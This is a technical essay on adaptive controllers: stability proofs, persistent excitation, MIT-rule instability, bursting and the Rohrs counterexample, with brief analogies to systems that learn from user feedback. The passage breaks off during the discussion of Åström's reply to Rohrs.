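# Controllers that keep learning in use: robustness when users and the controller shape the data

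## How an adaptive controller works and what its stability proofs assume

Adaptive control is the engineering of controllers that change their own settings while they run. An ordinary controller, such as a thermostat or a car's cruise control, applies a fixed rule to its measurements. An adaptive controller also uses those measurements to revise its rule. The field developed in the 1950s through work on autopilots. A fast aircraft behaves differently at different speeds and altitudes, and constant settings might have confined it to a small part of its flight range (Annaswamy and Fradkov, *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, 2021).

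Muscle-controlled cursors, recommender systems and AI assistants that companies update on user feedback share the same main difficulty, which is that the data they learn from depend on what they have just done and often on how people reacted. Such systems sometimes stay stable and sometimes drift, oscillate or settle into behavior nobody chose. The question of when they stay stable has a complete mathematical answer in the simplest case, and the conditions attached to that answer explain much of what goes wrong in harder cases.

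### One loop, then a second

In cruise control, engineers call the car the *plant*, the thing being controlled. The speed the driver sets is the *reference*. A hill or a headwind is a *disturbance*, an outside influence that the controller does not command. The controller measures the car's speed, subtracts it from the reference to get the speed error, and opens the throttle in proportion to that error. The car's speed changes, and the new measurement sets the next throttle opening. This loop is called *feedback*. The *feedback gain*, k, sets how much the throttle opens for a given speed error.

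Suppose an engineer chose k for an empty car, and the owner hitches a loaded trailer to it. The same throttle opening now produces less acceleration, so the car recovers its speed more slowly. A second, outer loop can correct this by monitoring the speed error over a longer period and changing k in the rule that the inner loop uses to set the throttle. Annaswamy and Fradkov trace this two-loop design to work by Whitaker and colleagues in 1958, and find the same idea in adaptive control methods today.

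Most update laws for the outer loop are some form of gradient descent, which moves each parameter in the direction that reduces the squared error. In the basic form, each parameter's rate of change is minus the product of the *adaptation gain*, the error and the signal that the parameter multiplies. In *Connections Between Adaptive Control and Optimization in Machine Learning*, Gaudio, Gibson and colleagues (2019) compare this law with the rule that trains neural networks and find nearly the same formula. Machine-learning practitioners usually shrink the step size as training goes on, but a controller whose plant may change later must not let its adaptation gain fade to zero.

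The outer loop can adapt the controller in two ways. In *direct* adaptation, it tunes the controller's own parameters, so the cruise control would adjust k without estimating the car's mass. In *indirect* adaptation, it first estimates the plant's parameters, say the mass and drag of the car with its trailer, and then computes the k that would suit a car with those values. This second step relies on *certainty equivalence*, which means acting as if the current estimate were correct. One engineer can then design the estimator and another the controller, but the controller acts as aggressively on a poor estimate as on a good one.

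The distinction between direct and indirect controllers is blurry. In his graduate course notes, *Nonlinear and Adaptive Control*, Liberzon (2013) writes the same small controller both ways, once with an estimate of the plant's unknown parameter and once with only a gain that rises until it is large enough. The equations are the same except for a shift by a constant. He remarks that whether such a controller is estimating anything depends more on the designer's philosophy than on the formula.

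### A stability proof for one unknown number

Let x be the deviation of some quantity from where it should be, and let u be the command. The plant is

dx/dt = a x + u

where a is a constant that the designer does not know. If a is negative, deviations die out by themselves. If a is positive they grow, as the tilt of an upright broom does, and only control can stop them. The controller and its update law are

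u = −k x,  dk/dt = g x²

with g > 0 as the adaptation gain. Together they give dx/dt = (a − k) x. Any k larger than a makes x shrink, and the update raises k for as long as x differs from zero. So it seems plausible that k eventually climbs past a. But x may be growing all that time, and a proof has to rule out that it outruns k.

The standard tool is a *Lyapunov function*, named after the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov: a quantity, similar to energy, that never increases as the system moves. Choose any number c larger than a, for instance c = a + 1, and define

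V = x²/2 + (k − c)²/(2g)

The first term measures the deviation, and the second the distance of k from a value that would work. Differentiating, and substituting the two equations of motion, gives

dV/dt = (a − k) x² + (k − c) x² = (a − c) x² = −x²

The update law is chosen to make the terms in k cancel, which removes the only term whose sign is unknown in advance. What remains is never positive, so V never increases. Because V would grow without limit if either x or k did, both stay bounded.

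It remains to show that x goes to zero. V starts at a finite value, falls at the rate x² and cannot drop below zero, so the integral of x² over all time is finite. This doesn't yet prove that x goes to zero, because a function with a finite integral can keep spiking to the same height if the spikes get narrower fast enough. But narrower spikes of the same height need steeper sides, and here dx/dt is bounded because x and k are. Barbalat's lemma makes this argument rigorous. The proof has to establish boundedness first. Liberzon mentions a famous paper by Monopoli that attempted a stability proof without establishing boundedness, after which people spent years trying to determine whether the claim was true anyway.

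The proof gives no comparable guarantee for k, which rises and levels off at a value that depends on where the system started. In this example, that value can be calculated because g x² + (k − a)² stays constant, so x and k move along an ellipse. With a = 5, g = 1, and a start at x = 1 and k = 0, k levels off near 10.1. Under indirect adaptation, where k stands for "estimate of a, plus one", the final estimate of a is about 9.1, although the true value is 5. The controller still brings x to zero, because any k above 5 is enough to hold it there, and k stops changing once x is zero.

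The same construction extends to plants that must follow a moving command. The slides *Adaptive Control Lectures* (2024) use aircraft roll as an example. The designer writes down a *reference model*, an equation for how the aircraft should roll when the pilot moves the stick. The controller commands the ailerons, the hinged surfaces on the wings, with one gain multiplying the measured roll rate and another multiplying the stick position. Each gain changes in proportion to the roll-rate error times the signal it multiplies. Annaswamy and Fradkov give the version for any number of states. Again the update cancels the terms that contain the unknown parameters, V never increases, and the tracking error goes to zero whether or not the gains reach the values the designer would have picked knowing those parameters.

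### What the proof took for granted

The first assumption is that no disturbance acts on the plant. With a constant disturbance d, dV/dt becomes −x² + x d, which is positive whenever x lies between zero and d. V can then increase, so the proof no longer holds. Because dk/dt = g x² is never negative, any small persistent error also keeps raising k, which is the simplest form of parameter drift.

The equation also has to be of the right *order*, meaning that one number x describes the plant's whole state. Real throttles, motors and wings also have delays and vibrations, which engineers call *unmodelled dynamics*. A larger k is always safe in the ideal plant, but a large enough k causes oscillation in a plant with a delay. The oscillation makes x² larger, so the update raises k further.

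The proof also assumes that u pushes x in the direction the designer expects. If the plant were dx/dt = a x − u, with a positive and k starting at zero, every increase in k would drive x away faster, and both would grow without bound. According to the University of Illinois' *Adaptive Control*, a lecture on the same example, the control theorist A. S. Morse conjectured in 1983 that no controller could stabilise such a plant if the sign of the control effect was unknown. The mathematician Roger Nussbaum disproved the conjecture that year. His controller multiplies the command by a function of k that swings between positive and negative values with growing effect, so that it eventually pushes hard enough in the right direction. Liberzon says that such controllers, which in effect search through the possible gains, may behave poorly during the search.

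Annaswamy and Fradkov list further conditions for plants where the controller measures only the output, not the full internal state. The designer must know the plant's order and its *relative degree*, roughly the number of integration steps between the command and the output. The plant must also have *stable zeros*, meaning that if a controller held the output exactly at its target, any remaining motion inside the plant would die out. Otherwise the output could track its target perfectly while some unmeasured quantity inside the plant grew.

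The last assumption, which is easy to miss in the notation, is that the plant property a does not respond to being controlled. It can vary within bounds, since the proof needs only some fixed c that stays above it, but the proof can fail if a depends on k. Suppose that the plant resists firmer control, so that a = a₀ + h k, where a₀ is positive and h measures the strength of the resistance. Then dx/dt = (a₀ − (1 − h) k) x. With h = 0.5 the controller still succeeds, although k must climb twice as far before x begins to shrink. With h = 1 the two effects cancel, x grows as if there were no controller, and k rises forever. No fixed c then stays above a, so there is no Lyapunov function of this kind. A steel beam or a car engine seldom reacts to control this way, but a person might.

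### When the data determine the parameters

In the example above, k stopped far from any true value. A controller that adjusts several parameters at once can also stop at wrong values. The signals that the parameters multiply form a vector φ(t), called the regressor. In the simplest setting, the measurable error is the sum of each parameter's error times the matching component of φ(t). Wrong parameters can therefore produce zero measurable error if the terms in this sum cancel for the current φ(t), and the update law then leaves those parameters unchanged.

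*Persistent excitation* is the condition that excludes this. A regressor is persistently exciting if there are a window length T and a number α > 0 such that, for every starting time t,

∫ φ(s) φ(s)ᵀ ds ≥ α I,  with s running from t to t + T

where I is the identity matrix. At a single instant φφᵀ carries information about one combination of the parameters only. The integral adds up the information over a window, and the inequality demands that every combination receive at least the amount α. In words: within any stretch of length T, whenever it begins, the inputs vary enough to expose an error in any mixture of the parameters. The phrase "for every starting time" matters, because a burst of varied input on the first day does nothing for a plant that changes on the second.

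In the roll example, the condition fails when the pilot holds the stick still. The roll rate settles at a constant multiple of the stick position, so the two signals in the regressor become proportional. An excess in one gain can then offset a shortfall in the other, and a whole line of gain pairs gives zero error. Some of those pairs would handle the next stick movement badly, but the controller can't tell from the data which ones until the pilot moves the stick. A steady sinusoidal stick motion would separate the effects of the two gains, because the roll rate would lag behind the stick and the signals would no longer be proportional.

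In the one-parameter example the regressor is x itself, so the controller removes the excitation when it succeeds in driving x to zero. A designer can restore the excitation by adding a test signal to the reference, but this worsens control. A driver who set 110 km/h does not want the car to wander between 105 and 115 so that it can refine its estimate of the trailer's mass. The Soviet engineer Feldbaum described this conflict in 1960 under the name *dual control*. Annaswamy and Fradkov explain that the command has to probe the plant and also be cautious with it, and that too much of either interferes with the other. Plain certainty equivalence has no term for either, so the controller does not probe for missing information or act more cautiously without it.

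### Three time scales, and bounds that permit damage

The control theorist Brian Anderson separates three time scales in an adaptive system. The first is that of the closed loop, or how long the car takes to return to its set speed with k held constant. The second is that of identification, or how long the outer loop takes to learn enough to change k appreciably. The third is how quickly the plant changes, whether slowly, as when a tank empties, or from one minute to the next, as when a trailer changes the load.

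Ideally, the car's speed changes fastest, the setting k more slowly, and the plant, here the car itself, most slowly. If k changes as quickly as the speed, it no longer works as a setting, and checking that the car is stable at every fixed value of k reveals little about its stability while k is changing. If the plant changes faster than identification can follow, the estimate is always out of date. Some failures of adaptive control occur when these time scales overlap, and some take the form of *bursting*, a sudden oscillation after a long quiet period.

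Slow identification has its own danger, which we can easily compute from the ellipse in the earlier example. The table varies only the adaptation gain, with a = 5 and a start at x = 1 and k = 0. The bottom row instead shows the result when the designer knows a and fixes k at 6.

| Adaptation gain g | Largest deviation x | Largest command, ignoring sign | Final k | Integral of x² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
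| 0.01 | 50 | 325 | 10.0 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 5.1 | 33 | 10.1 | 10.1 |
| 100 | 1.1 | 10.5 | 16.2 | 0.16 |
| none (a known) | 1 | 6 | 6 | 0.5 |

In every adaptive row, the theorem guarantees that all signals stay bounded and x goes to zero. Yet with g = 0.01, the deviation grows fiftyfold before k is large enough to shrink it, and the command peaks at more than fifty times what the informed designer needs. Anderson gives the example of a small electric motor for which the theory allows a current large enough to burn it out. The theorem is still correct, because the current is bounded. Such a proof establishes that a bound exists, but the bound's size depends on a and the starting error, which the designer doesn't know.

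Measures of accumulated loss do not solve this problem, because averaging over a long enough run makes any single catastrophe look small. Gaudio and colleagues point out a strong similarity between the Lyapunov bound on the integrated squared error and *regret*, which online learning defines as the learner's total loss minus the loss of the best fixed parameter chosen in hindsight. In the table, the integral of x² is finite in every row, so the average loss per unit of time falls to zero even for g = 0.01.

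Judging by these figures, a large g seems best for a plant with no delays, vibrations or noise. In the third row, k ends at 16, more than three times the minimum needed, and in a real machine that surplus can set off an oscillation in the dynamics that the model left out.

### Where a person enters the loop

In the roll example, the human being appears only as the source of the reference signal. Designers normally secure persistent excitation by choosing that signal, an option that Annaswamy and Fradkov mention, but a pilot chooses it in order to fly and has no reason to supply informative data. A person can also be part of the plant. When someone steers a cursor with muscle signals, through a *decoder* that turns the signals into commands, their reaction times and habits become part of the dynamics that the decoder has to control, and a simple model omits them. Users also learn to push harder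 when the cursor is sluggish, or find a trick that suits the current decoder, while the decoder is updating itself on the results. With such *co-adaptation*, the a that the proof treats as constant changes in response to k, by a rule that the model does not specify. The result of the small calculation above depended on whether the reaction strength h stayed below one, and a person's h may itself change with practice, fatigue or alarm.

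## Two early failures, the MIT rule and bursting

The *MIT rule* is the update law from the two-loop design that Whitaker and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed in 1958. The rule came out of that decade's autopilot research. The *Proceedings Of The Self Adaptive Flight Control Systems Symposium* (1959) include a contribution from MIT and a talk by Honeywell on its "History and Philosophy in the Adaptive Control Field". Bernhardsson and Åström, in their lecture slides *Adaptive Control*, call this the brave period, when engineers had an idea, hacked a system together and flew it without any analysis. Brian Anderson's *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory* (2005) opens its list of the field's troubles with the "unpredictable failure" of the MIT rule. The failure is hard to predict partly because it depends on the commands the user gives.

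### One unknown gain

Suppose an engineer knows how a plant responds over time but not how strongly. The reference r passes through an adjustable gain k and then through the plant kₚZ(s). The *transfer function* Z(s) is shorthand for a differential equation, where s stands for differentiation with respect to time. The gain kₚ is positive but otherwise unknown. The reference model is kₘZ(s), so the plant's output y matches the model's output yₘ when k = kₘ/kₚ.

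If k stays constant, the error e = y − yₘ equals (k kₚ − kₘ) Z r. Its slope with respect to k is kₚ Z r, which is yₘ times the constant kₚ/kₘ. Gradient descent on the squared error therefore gives

dk/dt = −g e yₘ

where the adaptation gain g absorbs the unknown constant. This derivation treats k as fixed, although the purpose of the rule is to change it. In the running loop, a change in k affects y only after the lag in Z, and the rule meanwhile keeps correcting an error that it may already have dealt with.

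A constant reference R shows the consequence. The model's output settles at kₘR times the steady gain Z(0), and we can fold the factor Z(0) into g as well. Then the only moving quantity on the right-hand side is y = kₚR Z k, so the loop is linear in k. Its free motions behave like e^(st), where s solves

s + g kₘ kₚ R² Z(s) = 0

Take Z = 1/(s² + as + b), a damped spring, and write G for g kₘ kₚ R². Multiplying out gives

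s³ + a s² + b s + G = 0

For small G, all three roots have negative real parts, so any motion dies out. At the border of instability, the loop oscillates steadily, with s = iω. Substituting this gives ω² = b from the imaginary terms and G = aω² from the real terms. The loop is therefore unstable once G exceeds ab.

With every constant set to 1, a command of 0.9 gives G = 0.81, and the loop is stable, although each oscillation is about 70% as large as the one before. A command of 1.8 gives G = 3.24, and the oscillation grows about fourfold per cycle. An engineer who tested only the smaller command would have seen some ringing and perhaps approved the system. Doubling the command quadruples G, whereas in an ordinary linear controller it would double the response without affecting stability.

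A smaller g keeps the loop stable under larger commands but slows learning for small ones. Bernhardsson and Åström list another fix, *normalisation*, which divides the update by a measure of signal size. If the divisor is 1 + yₘ², the command of 1.8 gives an effective G of 3.24/4.24, or 0.76, and the loop is stable. With this divisor and all constants at 1, no constant command can bring G to the limit. In general, the designer still needs an upper bound on kₚ to choose g.

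With the simpler plant 1/(s + 1), the equation for s is only quadratic, so a constant command cannot destabilise the rule, but a varying command still can. Åström (1989), in *Adaptive Control: A Perspective*, mapped the stable region for this plant under a sinusoidal command and found that the rule could be stable at one frequency and unstable at another. At low adaptation gains it was stable throughout, if the model was right.

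### A delay that the model leaves out

When the plant differs from the model, even very slow adaptation can fail. Anderson's example is a plant with a delay that the model lacks. We can analyse slow adaptation by *averaging*. If g is small, k hardly moves during one cycle of the command, so we can hold k fixed, compute the average of e·yₘ over a cycle, and use that average to work out how k drifts over many cycles.

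Let the delay be τ seconds and the command a sinusoid of frequency ω. The plant's output then lags the model's by the angle ωτ, and the average of their product is proportional to cos(ωτ). With P for the average of (Z r)², the averaged update law is

dk/dt = −g kₘ P (kₚ k cos(ωτ) − kₘ)

When the cosine is positive, raising k raises the bracket, which pushes k back down, so k settles. When the cosine is negative, raising k lowers the bracket, so k rises faster. The correction has changed sign because the plant's output is more than a quarter cycle out of phase with the model's. The table gives values for a delay of one second.

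| Period of the command | Lag | cos(ωτ) | Where k settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 s | 18° | 0.95 | 1.05 times kₘ/kₚ |
| 5 s | 72° | 0.31 | 3.2 times kₘ/kₚ |
| 3 s | 120° | −0.50 | nowhere, k grows exponentially |

In the middle row, the rule is stable but settles at a gain ten times higher than the one with the smallest mean squared error, which is 0.31 times kₘ/kₚ at that period. In the bottom row, a smaller g slows the growth of k but doesn't stop it. Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985) describe this instability of slow adaptation as a new phenomenon and link it to small "parasitic" lags in the plant. If a command mixes several frequencies, each adds its own cosine to a sum, weighted by its power after passing through Z. The sum stays positive while the user moves the stick slowly, but a spell of rapid movements can turn it negative.

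Åström also compared the MIT rule with an update law from Lyapunov theory, which multiplies the error by the command instead of by yₘ. With a perfect model of a first-order plant, the Lyapunov law is stable for any adaptation gain. He then gave the plant a second lag, sixteen times faster than the one in the model, and applied sinusoidal commands. The correct controller gain was 1.0. At 3.9 radians per second, the gain settled at 1.059 under the MIT rule and 21.5 under the Lyapunov law. At 4.1, it settled at 1.066 under the MIT rule, while the Lyapunov law was unstable. The Lyapunov law had the stronger stability proof but tolerated a narrower range of command frequencies once the model was slightly wrong.

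Averaging also makes such calculations much shorter. By Åström's count, a gradient rule gives ten coupled equations even for a second-order plant with four unknown parameters, and averaging reduces these to four, one per parameter. The theorems that justify averaging require a small g, but he reports that it often works well when g is large.

### Drift along a line, then a burst

*Bursting* needs neither a fast command nor a large one. It can occur while the plant sits at its set-point, apparently under perfect control. Consider a tank of water with an electric heater, and let y be the water's temperature above the room's and u the heater power. Then

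dy/dt + c y = b u

where c measures how fast the tank loses heat and b how fast the heater warms it. An indirect adaptive controller estimates both, as ĉ and b̂, and applies certainty equivalence. To make deviations from the set-point r die out at the rate d, the desired *bandwidth*, it commands

u = [(ĉ − d) y + d r] / b̂

Once the temperature is constant, dy/dt is zero and the data give one equation, c y = b u, which fixes only the ratio b/c. The equation still holds if b and c are multiplied by the same factor λ. In the tank, changing λ corresponds to changing the amount of water. Twice as much water warms and cools half as fast, but needs the same power to stay at 60 degrees. The estimates can therefore drift along the line b̂ = λb, ĉ = λc. Measurement noise is enough to move them, and an estimator that discounts old data also gradually loses the information it gained while the tank was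 warming up.

Substituting estimates from this line into the controller gives

dy/dt = (bd/b̂)(r − y)

so the closed loop's *pole*, the rate constant in its free motion, is at −bd/b̂. The set-point remains a resting point wherever the estimates lie on the line, which is why the drift is invisible in the temperature record. Now let b = c = 1 and d = 5. With correct estimates the pole is at −5. If both estimates fall to 0.5, the controller acts as if there were twice the water, pushes twice as hard, and the pole moves to −10. This loop looks even better than the designed one. If both estimates reach −0.1, the pole is at +50. They now describe a tank that warms itself and a heater that cools it, which is physically absurd but fits the resting data as well as the truth does. A deviation of one millionth of a degree would grow to a full degree in about 0.28 time units.

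As b̂ approaches zero from above, the feedback gain grows without limit. If a computer updates b̂ in steps, b̂ may jump over zero, and in a real plant the high gain could excite unmodelled dynamics before b̂ gets there. A sampled controller can also lose stability more gently. Anderson gave an example in *Adaptive systems, lack of persistency of excitation and bursting phenomena* (1985), which Annaswamy and Fradkov retell. In it, the deviation at each step is the previous deviation times a factor that depends on one adapted parameter. A constant set-point doesn't determine that parameter, so the parameter can drift until the factor reaches −1. Deviations then flip sign at each step without shrinking, and a single disturbance pulse sets off an oscillation.

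The burst ends because the plant's movement produces a prediction error that changes the estimates. A model with estimates λb and λc predicts a rate of change of λ(−c y + b u), which is λ times the true rate, so the prediction error is (λ − 1) dy/dt. At rest, this error is zero for every λ. During the burst, dy/dt is large, so the error is large and the update law moves the estimates towards values that make the loop stable. The temperature then settles, dy/dt returns to zero, and the drift can begin again.

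Motion alone doesn't guarantee this. Bernhardsson and Åström show that if u is always −k times y, with k fixed, a line of estimate pairs fits the data however much y moves, because u adds no information beyond y. In the tank, the data can still determine a single pair, either because a nonzero set-point adds a constant to u or because the feedback gain changes with the estimates.

### A disturbance of any size will do

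Tsakalis (1997), in *Bursting Scenaria in Adaptive Algorithms*, proves that small disturbances can cause large bursts for a wide class of estimators. His main requirement is that the estimates converge to the truth when the data are clean and varied, which designers want anyway.

The proof constructs the failure in two phases. In the first, the input signals are varied but very weak. The true parameters and some wrong parameters then give nearly the same predictions, so a very small disturbance can imitate the difference. With that disturbance, the data fit the wrong parameters perfectly, and a good estimator converges to them. In the second phase, the input becomes large in the direction where the parameter error matters. The prediction error is then about the size of the input times the parameter error, even if the disturbance was tiny. The construction still works with a smaller disturbance,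 but it needs weaker inputs and usually a longer first phase.

Tsakalis simulates this with the plant dy/dt = u + d, where d is now a disturbance. The controller should make y follow dy/dt = r − y, which calls for u = r − y when there is no disturbance. For 85 time units, the reference r is a small oscillation and the disturbance is −5y. The controller adapts towards u = r + 4y, which gives the intended dy/dt = r + 4y − 5y = r − y. Then the disturbance stops and the reference steps up to 1. The plant now follows dy/dt = r + 4y, which is unstable, so the output bursts until the parameters recover. The bursts recur as the two phases alternate.

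This is a worst case, and random noise would seldom resemble a feedback law for so long. But Tsakalis notes that unmodelled dynamics can have the same effect. An operator could too, by pushing the plant back by hand whenever it strays, which adds a disturbance much like −5y. The controller then adapts to the plant and operator combined, and the fault appears when the operator stops.

### Remedies and their price

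Slow adaptation lengthens the quiet interval because the estimates take longer to drift to dangerous values, but it doesn't remove the line along which they drift. The same update law must also end the burst, so a small adaptation gain lets the burst grow for longer.

Another option is to switch adaptation off at rest with a *dead zone*, which ignores errors below a threshold. In Tsakalis's simulation, disturbances reached 0.5 and he set the threshold at 0.6. The bursts shrank considerably, but the controller now tolerated real errors, with a peak close to 2 for a command of 1. He got better results by keeping the ordinary update law and restricting it to parameter values consistent with past measurements. After an early burst, data from that burst kept the estimates out of the dangerous region, and the tracking error went to zero whenever the disturbance was absent. This method requires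 more computation and a reliable bound on the disturbance at every instant. If the bound is wrong, no parameter values may remain, and the procedure then has to restart.

Leakage and projection, two standard ways of keeping parameters bounded, do not always prevent bursting. *Exponentially Stable Adaptive Control Under Semi-PE Condition* (2022) points out that they don't make the estimates converge without persistent excitation. *Partial Excitation in Parameter Learning* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites demonstrations of bursting with and without leakage. Tsakalis's bursting controller used projection, but onto a fixed region that contained unstable settings.

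Adding excitation addresses the cause. Bernhardsson and Åström call a step exciting of order one and a sinusoid exciting of order two, which roughly means that a step can determine one parameter and a sinusoid two. A small sinusoid on the tank's set-point would therefore determine both b and c, but the temperature would never settle. The sinusoid also can't be arbitrarily small. According to Annaswamy and Fradkov, behaviour stays bounded if the level of excitation exceeds a constant times the largest disturbance. Tsakalis's first phase shows what can happen below that level, since its signals are varied but too weak.

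Several recent designs reduce the probing over time. *Asymptotically Vanishing Excitation Without Loss of Parameter Convergence* (2026) ties the amplitude of the probing signal to a measure of the estimates' remaining uncertainty, so the signal fades as they converge. The signal must fade more slowly than that uncertainty, or learning stops too early. Convergence is also slower than with constant probing. *Stochastic Adaptive Control for Systems with Nonlinear Parameterization* (2026) adds a fading signal to a certainty-equivalence controller and proves stability even when the estimates never reach the true values. Other methods keep using informative data from a limited period. *Initial Excitation-based Adaptive Observers for Discrete-Time LTI Systems* (2025) requires varied input only during an initial phase, after which the input can decay to zero. *Data-Driven Robust Model Reference Adaptive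 Control with Parameter Convergence* (2026) likewise replaces persistent excitation with a condition on a finite batch of data. For the tank, the controller would keep using data recorded as the tank warmed up on the first day.

A designer can also estimate fewer parameters. If the designer fixes b̂ from the data sheet and adapts only ĉ, a constant set-point is enough to determine ĉ, and the estimates can no longer drift along a line. The pole is still at −bd/b̂, so if the data sheet is wrong by a factor of two, the loop is twice or half as fast as intended. This error is permanent but bounded, and the pole keeps the right sign.

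Work on *partial excitation* automates this choice. Cao and colleagues compute, while the system runs, which combinations of parameters the data determine. Without noise, the error in those combinations shrinks to zero exponentially. Several estimators that observe different parts of the same problem can exchange estimates to recover parameters that none could find alone. The controller in *Composite Learning Adaptive Control under Non-Persistent Partial Excitation* (2024) also corrects the combinations that the data determine and leaves the error in the others unchanged. In the tank, it would learn the ratio b/c and leave the remaining combination at its starting value. This prevents the drift, but it also leaves a bad starting value uncorrected.

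Remembering old data and freezing undetermined parameters are safest when the plant is constant. Tsakalis proves that for slowly changing plants, dead zones give no useful limit on the peak error, because the plant can change while the signals contain no information about the change. Suppose someone slowly drains the tank to a tenth of its volume while the water stays at the set temperature. If heat loss and the heat delivered per unit of power stay the same, b and c both grow tenfold, but the required power and all measurements at rest are unchanged. If the controller keeps its old estimates, the closed-loop pole moves from −5 to −50, and any delay in the heater matters ten times as much at the next change of set-point.

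## The Rohrs counterexample and instability from unmodelled dynamics

By the end of the 1970s, several groups had proved that adaptive controllers are stable if the designer knows the plant's relative degree and an upper limit on its order. In his 1982 MIT thesis, Charles Rohrs examined what happens when the plant also has fast dynamics that the model omits. In the main published account, *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985) made one of the simplest adaptive controllers with a stability proof fail on a plant that an ordinary controller could have handled easily.

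### A plant with two extra poles

The designer's model is 2/(s + 1), a first-order plant with a time constant of one second. The simulated plant is

2/(s + 1) · 229/(s² + 30s + 229)

The second factor has a steady gain of 1 and poles at −15 ± 2i. Its free motion dies out about fifteen times faster than the modelled part's and hardly oscillates. The reference model has its pole at −3 and is usually given as 3/(s + 3).

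With r as the command, y as the measured output, yₘ as the model's output and e = y − yₘ, the controller and its update laws are

u = kᵣ r − k y,  dkᵣ/dt = −e r,  dk/dt = e y

Both adaptation gains are 1. Setting kᵣ = 1.5 and k = 1 would make the design model match the reference model exactly. The simulations start at kᵣ = 1.14 and k = 0.65.

If k stays fixed, the free motions of the loop on the real plant solve

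s³ + 31s² + 259s + 229 + 458k = 0

At the border of instability, s = iω, and the imaginary terms give ω² = 259, so ω is 16.1 radians per second, or about 2.6 cycles per second. The real terms give 229 + 458k = 31 × 259, so k = 17.0. A fixed controller at the ideal gain of 1 therefore has a safety factor of 17. At 16.1 radians per second, the plant's output lags its input by half a cycle, so feedback meant to oppose a deviation reinforces it. The design model has no such limit on the gain, and the update laws do not keep k below 17.

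### From a steady output to instability

Rohrs and colleagues ran this plant with the following commands and disturbances, where each disturbance adds to the measured output.

| Command r | Disturbance | Length of plotted run | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | none | 20 s | unstable |
| 0.3 + 2.0 sin 8t | none | 20 s | no instability seen |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | 72 s | unstable |
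| 2 | 0.5 sin 8t | 560 s | unstable |
| 0 | 3 | 1,120 s | unstable |

In the first run, the command contains a rapid oscillation that the reference model mostly filters out, passing 18% of its amplitude with a lag of 79 degrees. With the starting gains, the plant passes only 7%, with a lag of 180 degrees. The update law raises kᵣ to reduce the error, but a larger kᵣ enlarges the part of the output that moves opposite to the command, so the average of −e r grows and kᵣ rises further. A delay caused the same sign reversal under the MIT rule. The authors chose a large oscillation so that the failure would appear within a reasonable simulation time.

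In this run, the oscillation and the gains first grew roughly in proportion to time. The whole loop then diverged while the gains were still well within the fixed-gain stability limit of the linearised system. A test that froze the gains at each moment would have shown a stable controller just before the failure, because freezing the gains removes the feedback through the update law. That feedback was by then strong enough to destabilise the loop.

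With a constant command R and an oscillating disturbance, k does drift towards 17, and averaging gives a rough estimate of how long it takes. Let A be the amplitude of the oscillation that remains in the measured output. It adds A²/2 to the average of e y, which pushes k up. A higher k lowers the mean output, so the other update law raises kᵣ to bring the mean back to R. Since the plant's steady gain is 2, the mean stays at R only if kᵣ = k + 1/2, and the two gains climb together along that line. Keeping kᵣ rising takes a small error in the mean output, and this error halves the push on k:

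dk/dt ≈ A²/4

At 16.1 radians per second, A equals the disturbance's amplitude divided by 1 − k/17. The loop amplifies the disturbance more as k approaches its limit of 17, and the drift accelerates. For a disturbance of 0.5, k reaches 17 after about 80 seconds by this formula. At 8 radians per second, the amplification peaks at 1.5 and then declines, and k takes about 590 seconds to reach the limit. The published traces run to 72 and 560 seconds respectively, and the second stops at the onset of instability. For most of that time, the output had apparently settled into a small, steady oscillation.

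The authors also tried a fast factor with less damping, 100/(s² + 8s + 100), and a disturbance of only 0.1 sin 8t. The gain k drifted more slowly, but its stability limit was lower, about 4.4 if the slow factor is still 2/(s + 1). The loop became unstable after about the same time as with the larger disturbance on the original plant.

Rohrs and colleagues stress that the gains drift however small the disturbance is, but the drift rate depends on the square of the disturbance's amplitude. A disturbance of 0.005 at 16.1 radians per second would therefore take about nine days to cause instability, instead of 80 seconds. An earlier version, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1982), *Robustness of Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, overstated the danger by reporting instability from a disturbance of 5.59 millionths, for which the formula gives about 20,000 years.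 Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, a report that preceded the journal paper, thanked two colleagues for finding errors in the earlier simulations. The corrected simulations used disturbances at least 60,000 times larger.

### The infinite-gain argument

Rohrs and colleagues explain the failures by treating adaptation as a block inside the loop. The block multiplies the error by a measured signal w, integrates the product over time, and multiplies the result by w again to produce a correction to the plant's command. The *gain* of a block is the largest ratio of output size to input size over all inputs and durations.

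Suppose w = b + c sin ωt and the error is a sin ωt. Their product contains the constant ac/2, because sin² ωt averages 1/2. The integral therefore contains a term that grows as act/2, and multiplying by w again gives an oscillation of amplitude ac²t/2. With c = 1, this correction is as large as the error after 2 seconds and fifty times as large after 100 seconds. The ratio grows without limit, so the gain from the error to the correction is infinite. The gain from the error to the parameters is also infinite, because the term act/2 is a drift in the parameters.

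A loop can have infinite gain and still be stable. Engineers often use controllers that integrate the error because their infinite gain for constant errors eventually removes those errors. In the adaptive loop, the high gain occurs at whatever frequency the error and w share, which a user or a disturbance can determine. If the plant lags by less than half a cycle at that frequency, the growing correction may still be harmless. If it lags by half a cycle, the correction adds to the error, and the loop becomes unstable once the growing gain exceeds the plant's attenuation.

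The standard proof avoids this problem with two conditions that do not depend on the size of the gain. The adaptation block must be *passive*, meaning it never gives out more energy than it has received. The rest of the loop must be *positive real*, meaning roughly that it never lags by more than 90 degrees. The design model satisfies the second condition, but the real loop lags by 133 degrees at 8 radians per second. Rohrs and colleagues argue that no physical plant can be positive real at every frequency, because every plant has some fast dynamics. They add that low-pass filtering the error does not help, because it only lowers the destabilising frequency.

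### Åström's reply and what the simulations establish

Rohrs and his colleagues concluded in 1982 that engineers could not use any of these algorithms with confidence, because instability would result "with a high probability". By 1985 they had limited the claim to the algorithms as presented in the literature and called instability "likely". They now accepted such algorithms where the designer could guarantee stability in another way, for instance by switching to a backup controller known to be stable.

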